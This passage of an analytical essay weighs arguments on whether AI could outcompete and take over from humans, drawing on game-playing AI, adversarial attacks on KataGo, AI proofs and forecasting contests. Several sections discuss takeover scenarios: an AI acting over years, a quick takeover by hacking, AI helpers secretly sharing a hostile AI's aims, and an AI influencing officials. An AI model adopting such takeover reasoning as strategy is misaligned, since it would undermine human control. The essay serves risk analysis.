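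Barak and Edelman treat the length of a project and the ease of checking its result together, but this example separates them. Hamilton and Perelman's work took decades, yet other mathematicians could check the finished proof without waiting to see how it turned out in practice. An AI might therefore learn to plan over long periods on projects with checkable results, then apply that skill to projects without them. If that worked well, humans' advantage in long-term strategy would be less secure than the essay suggests.

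Another reader objected that an AI needs only one winning strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists to justify their title, which general remarks about diminishing returns can't do. The title does overstate the case, since the essay opens with a disclaimer that its claims are only more likely to be true than false. But the reader asks for too much. Even if a winning strategy existed, a takeover would be improbable if the AI couldn't tell that strategy from a hundred others that looked just as promising. Unlike a chess program in training, it couldn't keep trying strategies until one worked, because a failed attempt would alert everyone.

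The objection is stronger against Barak and Edelman's picture of a takeover. They imagine an AI founding companies, winning elections in several countries and building secret laboratories, all of which would take years. A quicker takeover, perhaps mostly by hacking, would fall within the range where they expect AI to excel. They think people could respond with AI of their own, for instance by producing far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would also stop human criminals. The result would then depend mainly on whether attackers or defenders gained more from the same tools, and much less on the length of anyone's plans.

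### Whose side the tools are on

All of this assumes that people would have capable AI they could rely on. Barak and Edelman think they would, because developers usually train AI to do well on objectives that cover a short stretch of output. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it had instead aimed for the best total score over a long text of its own, it could have written "blah" over and over, because only the first few would be hard to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this. Barak and Edelman conclude that training for a short-term objective won't consistently produce a long-term goal unless the goal helps with that objective.

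Researchers might also be able to get safe tools by taking useful short-term parts out of a long-term system, much as Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero.

The GPT-3 example is weaker evidence now than it was in 2022, because developers have since trained language models with reinforcement learning on whole multi-step tasks. Even then, Barak and Edelman conceded in a footnote that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals. They thought preventing this would be easier than giving good values to an AI meant to have long-term goals.

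The AI Futures Project makes an argument against Narayanan and Kapoor that applies equally to Barak and Edelman. Ordinary computer security works partly because people know that programs such as their spam filter aren't working against them. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its staff, so it has to care about loyalty as well as good locks. People would be in the same position if some of the AI systems helping them fight another AI might share that AI's aims. How evenly matched the sides were would depend on how many of those systems people could trust.

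### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the problem is this hard. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and prefer to discuss power.

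People can become far more powerful without becoming more intelligent. Barak and Edelman estimate that the scientific revolution led to a ten-thousandfold increase in economic output, although people had the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. They say Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on. Since people developed language, individual brainpower has seldom been what limited human progress.

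The AI Futures Project argues that evolution had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters. In a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never claimed a biological limit and would not expect a time-travelling savanna-dweller to predict elections. In their view, people are capable because they have mastered their tools, and AI is one of those tools. Progress in AI can therefore improve both sides of a comparison between humans and AI.

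This is a fair answer to the argument from evolution, but it creates a difficulty. If human ability includes any AI that people use, AI can hardly ever outperform humans, because a person who copies the machine's answer will do as well as the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this in their prediction about forecasting by giving the human team only "simple automated tools", which makes the prediction testable. A claim about loss of control needs to be equally specific about tools. The tools that matter are the ones people would still control during the conflict, and we can't work out which those would be from a definition of human ability.

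Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. People can refuse an AI access to a bank account, a laboratory or the internet, whereas a human chess player can't forbid Stockfish to move its queen. However, limits that people impose last only while people keep imposing them, and the guide calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view as much a prescription as a prediction, as the words "should be" suggest.

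Some limits also affect only those who obey the rules. A company can't legally sell a new drug without clinical trials, but a hostile AI would ignore such rules, although it would still need electricity and machinery. The AI Futures Project adds that the most cautious users don't determine how fast AI spreads. It focuses less on hospitals than on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it expects a superintelligent AI to help its developers by influencing officials to cut red tape. That would require a very persuasive AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. Even without one, it would still matter who adopts AI first, because a few powerful, reckless users could have more effect than millions of careful ones.

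### "Most tasks aren't like chess"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan sorts the limits on human performance into three kinds: computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and knowledge limits (as in medical research). His thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". The slides don't define the terms, but the idea is fairly clear. People lose to chess engines because they can't calculate enough. A writer who could calculate a million times faster presumably wouldn't write a business letter a million times better, because a letter can only do so much. A medical researcher lacks facts about the human body, and someone has to run experiments to find them. According to the guide, forecasting isn't like chess either, because it takes fairly little computation to get nearly everything out of the available data.

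The classification helps explain why a huge lead in one task might not appear in another, but it can be hard to tell in advance which kind of limit a task has. Working out a protein's shape seemed to be limited by knowledge until AlphaFold turned much of the problem into computation. It could do so only because it had learned from many shapes that people had already measured. Experiments were still needed, but one set of them could now help work out many more shapes than before. Nobody knows how many other problems in medicine are like this.

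Barak and Edelman recall that teams of humans and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, uses the history of chess as a parallel for how Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may age. But it considers them closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

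### The 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation called STABL and explain the view behind it. Much of the earlier position remains. They consider AI a transformative general-purpose technology, and they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than any lack of capability. They want a range of defences against AI risks, with a central place for resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand shocks and adapt to them. They contrast this view with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome all human and organisational obstacles, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's fiercest critics.

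Their attitude to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, has shifted. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they hardly discussed it because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. They argued that obstacles outside the system would remain however well it redesigned itself. A footnote admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. The 2026 research agenda puts measuring progress towards it first, as a source of early warnings. The three still model AI progress differently from most people who forecast an intelligence explosion, and they say this is why they want to test such claims.

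A sceptic might answer the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but call this only the start of the analysis. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This approach makes sense for medicine, but it conflicts somewhat with the idea that outside limits will contain AI. Unlike the rules of chess, which never change, many of the obstacles that slow AI down are ones people have strong reasons to remove. Some of those obstacles may also be limiting AI's power, and reformers would have to work out which ones before removing them.

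Finally, *The missing quadrant* distinguishes tasks mainly by whether anyone can easily verify the result, rather than by what limits human performance, as the 2025 slides did. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Their distinction is close to Barak and Edelman's between a product that people can judge on its merits and a strategy that they can't, and it puts chess, which has an exact score, among the verifiable tasks. It is also easier to test than a claim about the limits of human ability. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing it by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, and the group plans to repeat the exercise regularly as models improve.

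## Whether the methods that won at games carry over

A claim that game results carry over to other domains can be about a trained system or about the method that produced it. Trained game programs have hardly transferred at all. AlphaZero's chess network takes in a chess position and returns probabilities for chess moves, so it couldn't play Go or drive a car. But DeepMind used the same algorithm to train a new network from scratch for each game, and each became superhuman. The methods have transferred more than the trained programs, though people disagree about how much further they can go.

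### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, bases a definition of intelligence on this difference. He calls a training algorithm, such as AlphaZero's, an "intelligent system" and the finished network it produces, such as AlphaZero's chess network, a "skill program". He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a given range of tasks, allowing for how unfamiliar those tasks are.

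Skill at one task is poor evidence of this efficiency, because developers can also produce skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar situation it has stored. With enough entries such a table could master any video game, but its entries for one game would not help it play another.

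We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and the abilities needed to learn it would work elsewhere too. In the 1970s many researchers expected the same of machines, thinking that a chess champion would need planning, perception and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue won without most of these. Chollet writes that its builders had learned how to make a chess program, and that neither the program nor that knowledge was useful beyond similar board games.

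He found the same pattern in OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

AlphaZero was also an inefficient learner by Chollet's measure, since it needed close to three billion chess positions. But an inefficient learner can still win by practising more if practice is very easy to get. Chollet's argument is strongest where practice is hard to get or the situation is new. He gives the example of driving, where 30 million recorded situations were not enough for a network to learn the task by imitation.

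In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) objects to treating narrow and general intelligence as points on one continuum. Commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and developers described IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 in similar terms. Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term coined by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

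This argument is convincing for programs trained to play games. Raising Stockfish's rating by another 44 points does not bring us closer to a machine that can chair a meeting. The argument is less convincing for GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions and was a first step toward its successors, today's general-purpose models.

Mitchell also warns that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. She groups complex mathematics with chess and Go, so AI's recent successes in mathematics fit her account better than they fit most sceptics'. A machine could be brilliant at proofs and still lack common sense. But if chess was comparatively easy for machines, other subjects that people find difficult, such as physics, may turn out to be easy for them too.

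### Long horizons and free retries

Barak and Edelman give a more specific reason to doubt that game methods will work in open settings. In reinforcement learning, a system may take a long series of actions before it receives any reward. Suppose it takes *H* steps, and each step has a probability *e* of leading to a dead end from which no later action can earn the reward. If the risks are independent, the chance that an attempt yields a useful signal is

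*P* = (1 − *e*)^*H*

With a 5 per cent risk at each step and 100 steps, *P* is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the system can learn how to succeed from only about one attempt in 169. *P* falls exponentially as the number of steps grows, and it is very sensitive to the risk at each step.

| Risk of a dead end per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
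| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A success rate of one in 169 is fine when each attempt takes a second on a computer, but unworkable when each attempt means running a company for ten years.

Games also let a program return to an earlier position. Suppose a task takes a hundred steps, and the program can save its position after every ten and go back there if the next ten go wrong. Each stretch of ten succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, so it takes 1.67 tries on average, and the whole task takes about 170 steps. Restarting from the beginning after each failure could take nearly 17,000. This reduction depends on recognising a dead end soon after reaching it. AlphaZero's network helps by estimating the result from any position.

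Self-play removes much of the remaining difficulty. When a program plays both sides, one of them wins every decisive game, so each of those games contains some moves worth copying. Even random moves eventually produce a checkmate. Barak and Edelman add that chess offers few legal moves at each turn, and that outside a game nobody can try an action, see what happens and then return to the same starting point.

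The formula describes a worst case, however. It assumes that mistakes are permanent and that no reward comes before the end, whereas people recover from most of their mistakes and can usually check a project halfway. It also treats the risk per step as fixed, but prior training can lower it. A program that starts from random text would never write a valid proof by luck, while a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics makes far fewer fatal errors. Cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the success rate over 100 steps from 0.6 to 37 per cent. This lower risk is probably a large part of why reinforcement learning began to work well on language models after years of success mainly in games.

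A system might also learn on short tasks and then act over long periods. Barak and Edelman accept this possibility, but doubt that such a system would learn much more on the job. They estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year, while future models will train on a trillion or so. (That is 500,000 years of reading. Their essay says 5 million, apparently by mistake.) If they are right, an AI that is good at ten-year plans will have learned most of that skill from tasks much shorter than ten years. The formula doesn't rule this out, because it only shows how hard it would be to learn such plans directly.

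### The attacks on KataGo

Self-play has its own drawback, because a program that practises only against copies of itself meets only the positions those copies produce. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned this way and became far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained programs solely to beat it.

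Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't read KataGo's parameters, but it could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond in any position, and it used those responses when it searched ahead. The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo was using.

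Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds it without KataGo detecting the danger. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move.

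The attacker plays Go badly. According to *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker. A single rating scale cannot represent such a circle. Tessa's defence of Elo ratings in Yudkowsky's story assumed there were no such circles. That assumption roughly holds among ordinary players, but it failed badly once someone trained an opponent to look for an exception.

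Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the project, learned the trick from the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this and two other defences. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but it lost to new ones. One used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The table includes a further result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR AI, the research group behind much of this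 work.

| KataGo network | Type of attack | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, retrained | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, retrained | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
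| May 2024, retrained | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 network was already superhuman with about 64 units of search per move, so every setting in the table is well above the human level.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, in each of which they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defence, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's site. The last attacker from the nine rounds, however, won 42 per cent even at 65,536. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and cyclic attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play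 itself is the problem, because an opponent with the same weaknesses never exploits them.

The May 2024 network was the newest they attacked, and KataGo has improved since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat it 2–1 by a different method. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game heavily. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes his comeback to avoiding fights and sticking to safe territory. He was protecting a lead with sound, cautious play, so his win doesn't show whether the cyclic weakness remains.

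Go should have been an easy game in which to build a reliable system. The rules are complete, an attacker has few options, and KataGo trained against an opponent that was always trying to win. Beginners can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation, yet KataGo was vulnerable to it despite its superhuman average play. There is therefore little reason to assume that an AI with excellent average results in an open setting will be free of such weaknesses.

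### When a blind spot matters

Stockfish has blind spots too, yet nobody beats it. The best-known involve fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces has a defence that its opponent can't break. A beginner can often see that such a position is a draw. But if one side is two rooks ahead, Stockfish may keep rating the position as winning until its search reaches the draw that the rules allow after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A programmer could probably fix this, but every change to Stockfish has to pass tests in actual games, and fortresses are so rare that a special rule for them would add complexity for almost no extra strength.

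KataGo's weakness differs from Stockfish's trouble with fortresses because an opponent can steer the game towards it. The cyclic attacker could create the position it needed in nearly every game, and it won. A player who wants a fortress against Stockfish must first survive long enough to build one, and even then gets only a draw.

So the number of an AI's weaknesses matters less than whether its opponents can find one and force the AI into a situation that exposes it. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by playing vast numbers of games against a copy that never changed. In a conflict with an AI, its developers might have such a copy. A similar AI might also be enough, since the cyclic attack worked on Go programs it wasn't developed against. Anyone without either would have to find the weakness during the conflict, against a system that might be learning from their attempts. KataGo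 is good evidence that superhuman systems can have fatal flaws, but weaker evidence that people would find one in time.

### General-purpose models at unfamiliar games

All these programs trained for a single game. A general-purpose model can attempt games that nobody trained it on, which comes closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 100 games in February 2026. They took popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, had a language model write simplified versions, and played these to find and fix problems. Each of 106 people then played ten of the games, spending two minutes on each.

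The models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also had two minutes of game time. The game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next key presses. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people, yet the best one reached only 8.5 per cent of the median human score. They did worst at games that required memory, planning or working out unstated rules. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause of the low scores, because the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games.

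The 8.5 per cent is a geometric mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight, and Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1 per cent of the human median as 1 per cent. A model that scored 1 per cent on 35 of 100 games and 20 per cent on the other 65 would get a geometric mean of about 7 per cent, although its ordinary average would be over 13 per cent. The real results were roughly like this. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, usually scored 10 to 30 per cent of the human median on the rest, and beat the median person at a few easy ones.

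The people also had years of experience with screens and moving objects, so the test did not compare two beginners, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The result still shows that in late 2025 a model could be excellent at university mathematics and poor at a phone game that was new to it. An AlphaZero-style program could probably learn many of the same games to a superhuman level, given a simulator and millions of attempts at each.

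Other researchers have tested whether training on games improves a language model at other tasks. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues had a small model play simple games, such as a three-card version of poker, against copies of itself. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose by several points, although the training contained no mathematics. They attribute the gain to habits useful in both the games and the tests, such as working through cases one at a time. In *Play to Generalize*, published the same year, Xie, Ma and colleagues reported a similar gain after using arcade games such as Snake to train a model that can read images.

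This is transfer of a trained ability, which no chess engine has shown. But the gains are modest, and practice may have brought out skills the models already had from reading. Shao, Li and colleagues gave a reason to suspect this in *Spurious Rewards*, also from 2025. They raised one model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points while rewarding its answers at random. The game experiments suggest that a broadly trained model can gain general skills from a narrow game, but not that games alone could produce a general-purpose model.

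### From games to proofs and programs

The most important transfer has been from games to verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check reliably. In the basic procedure, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The program scores the answers, as the rules of chess scored AlphaZero's games.

In its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek described trying two methods from games on language models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score, raised one model's result on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek had much less success with a tree search like AlphaZero's. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and it proved hard to train a network to judge half-finished reasoning.

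Search works better when a computer can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify each inference. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a clear application of AlphaZero's methods outside board games. In 2019, Chollet had written that he knew of no such application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero.

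By 2026 AI was settling questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer. In October of that year OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. OpenAI's models found the proof, and it was checked in Lean. The conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. When ripples that start as a wide ring meet at the centre, the water there rises for a moment much higher than it did anywhere at the start. Sogge conjectured that such peaks are so brief that they largely even out over a short stretch of time.

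The conjecture gives the exact amount. Mathematicians can measure the size of a wave by averaging the *p*-th power of its height, which gives tall peaks more weight as *p* increases. They then ask how smooth the wave must be at the start to keep this average under control later, and they count smoothness in derivatives. For waves in *n* dimensions, controlling the average at a single moment takes

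(*n* − 1)(1/2 − 1/*p*)

derivatives when *p* is greater than 2. According to the conjecture, averaging over a period of time as well reduces the requirement by almost 1/*p*, provided that *p* is at least 2*n*/(*n* − 1).

The proof also settled two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, because local smoothing implies both in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

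Proving theorems in Lean looks very like chess in some ways. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without anyone having to interpret the result, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. But a proof has no fixed list of moves. At any point a mathematician can introduce a new definition, prove an intermediate result nobody has thought of, or borrow a technique from another field. Barak and Edelman gave the small number of legal moves as one reason for AlphaZero's success, and AI's results in mathematics show that it can succeed without this. Their other reason was that AlphaZero could retry freely. Mathematics allows that too, and it also gives an exact score.

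Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For a famous conjecture, mathematicians have mostly answered these questions already. A researcher starting a new field has to answer them alone, and may not learn for years whether they chose well.

Programming is further from chess. Tests give a quick score, and a programmer can run the same code a thousand times, but tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Chollet observes that optimising for one measure encourages shortcuts in everything the measure leaves out. A program can pass all its tests and still be insecure, impossible to maintain or not what the customer wanted. Formal proof can help by showing that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to get the specification right.

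Results in mathematics and programming show that the methods can work beyond small, finite games, but not yet that they can work without a reliable score. Results in open-ended work are much more mixed. Developers can extend the methods to other kinds of work by building simulators and automatic graders. For example, an AI could practise negotiation on simulated customers millions of times. But it would be learning to persuade the simulated customers, and its skill would carry over only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

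## Whether forecasting and persuasion leave room above human skill

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction based on their doubts about superhuman AI. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

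An AI that could foresee political events and talk people into anything would have much of what a takeover requires. Forecasting is also easier to test than most open-ended skills. Unlike chess, politics has no list of legal moves and no perfect simulator, but a well-written forecasting question eventually gets a definite answer, so we can compare how accurately people and machines predicted it.

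### What nobody can predict

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on irreducible error, the error that remains for any predictor because the outcome is partly random. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows how it works. Suppose an event has probability *p* and a forecaster gives it probability *f*. The forecaster scores (1 − *f*)² if the event happens and *f*² if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. On average the score will be

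*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The term (*f* − *p*)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero when *f* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) remains however good the forecaster is. If *p* is 0.6, a perfect forecaster averages 0.24 and someone who always answers 50 per cent averages 0.25, so skill can improve the score by only 0.01. Overconfidence makes a much larger difference, since a forecaster who says 90 per cent averages 0.33. If *p* is 0.95, the perfect forecaster averages 0.05 and the constant 50 per cent still averages 0.25, which leaves much more room for skill.

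The formula treats *p* as fixed, but *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. Elections in which the favourite appears to have a 60 per cent chance might come in two equally common kinds, with the favourite winning 90 per cent of the time in one and 30 per cent in the other. A forecaster who could tell them apart using private polling would have an average floor of 0.15, well below the 0.24 that seemed irreducible. So would a forecaster who could tell them apart using public data that others had misread.

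So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if trained people already get nearly everything out of the evidence they have and AI doesn't obtain much better evidence. The AI Futures Project gives a reason to doubt the second condition. It points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how good a learner it would have to be to get something useful about society from them.

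The group answers the first claim with the history of forecasting. Philip Tetlock began measuring forecasts systematically around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people who did better than the previous best. Later came teams of superforecasters, better ways of weighting a crowd's answers, and software for building probability models. Someone looking for the limit of human skill would have named professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010. This history is a good reason not to trust the latest apparent limit, but it is a weaker guide to how much improvement remains, because some of the early gains were easy ones that came from keeping score at all.

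### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run the most useful series of contests. Each season, ten of its best human forecasters and a group of AI bots answer the same questions about the following months, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The bots can't see the humans' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then compares their combined forecast (usually the median) with the combined forecast of the ten humans.

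The score compares how much probability the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and −20 means roughly that the bots gave the true outcome 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists every season so far.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
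|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals for a year, then almost closed the gap. Metaculus scored the spring 2026 season on 99 shared questions. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of them, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individual professionals kept more of a lead than the team score suggests. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten still did in summer. The score also depends on which bots are included. It fell to −12.08 when Wilson combined all 274 summer entrants instead of the best ten.

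The Metaculus Cup is an open contest of about fifty questions in which people and bots compete individually. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 per cent, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). (Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributes to the AI Futures Project.) By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September, and AFP reported that no AI had won it before.

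With only fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Only two of the humans who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten again when Alexander looked at the summer standings in July, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. The Cup shows that the best bots are now among the best individual forecasters, but it can't show that they are better, and it doesn't compare them with a team.

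### The dispute over ForecastBench

A third contest, ForecastBench, has produced the strongest claims for AI and the sharpest dispute over what a score means. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already put a price or a probability on the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no single model had done before.

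Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objections are sound. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. This matters a good deal for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about teams. Good Judgment also suspected that the models' forecasts largely reproduced market prices. Every entrant receives a recent price with each market question, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

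*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster could score by copying. On the benchmark's scale, perfect forecasts score 100, and forecasting 50 per cent every time scores 50. The market scores in August 2026 were as follows.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
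| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models barely beat uninformed guessing when they weren't shown the market price, and even when they were, they did worse than if they had simply repeated it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is fair to test them on their own, and both did better than the price when tested that way.

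The superforecasters also had the market price, and some of them wrote that they had relied on it. Everyone in the contest therefore started from the same crowd estimate, and the best people and the best machine improved on it by similar, small amounts. We would expect this result if the crowd is already near the limit of what anyone could know, but a shared starting point would also bring the scores together if that limit were far off.

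### Why a tie fits both views

The Metaculus results for 2026 could come from bots that have reached a ceiling near human level or from bots that are still improving and will pass it. Scores close to that level would look the same for a while in either case. The bots gained about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then one point by summer. Perhaps they have no room left to improve, but Wilson finds the last change far too small to distinguish from chance.

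Better data could show whether the bots have reached a ceiling or can still pull ahead of people. Given the uncertainty in the spring result, Metaculus would often miss a bot lead of two or three points with 99 questions a season. It would need about 650 shared questions, or several seasons' worth, to have a good chance of detecting a two-point lead. A ceiling would produce a tie that persisted over many questions while the underlying models kept improving at other things. If the bots pulled steadily ahead of people answering the same questions at the same time, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the two-year-old human scores.

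AI should also be compared with the kind of human team described in the prediction. Metaculus's "team" is a statistical combination of ten people's answers, so a group that discussed the evidence and used simple tools might do better. On the evidence so far, AI has caught up with trained humans at forecasting but has not meaningfully outperformed them. *AI is not normal technology* counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be, but for forecasting, only the claim that the prediction will soon be falsified is defensible.

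### Alexander and Reeves

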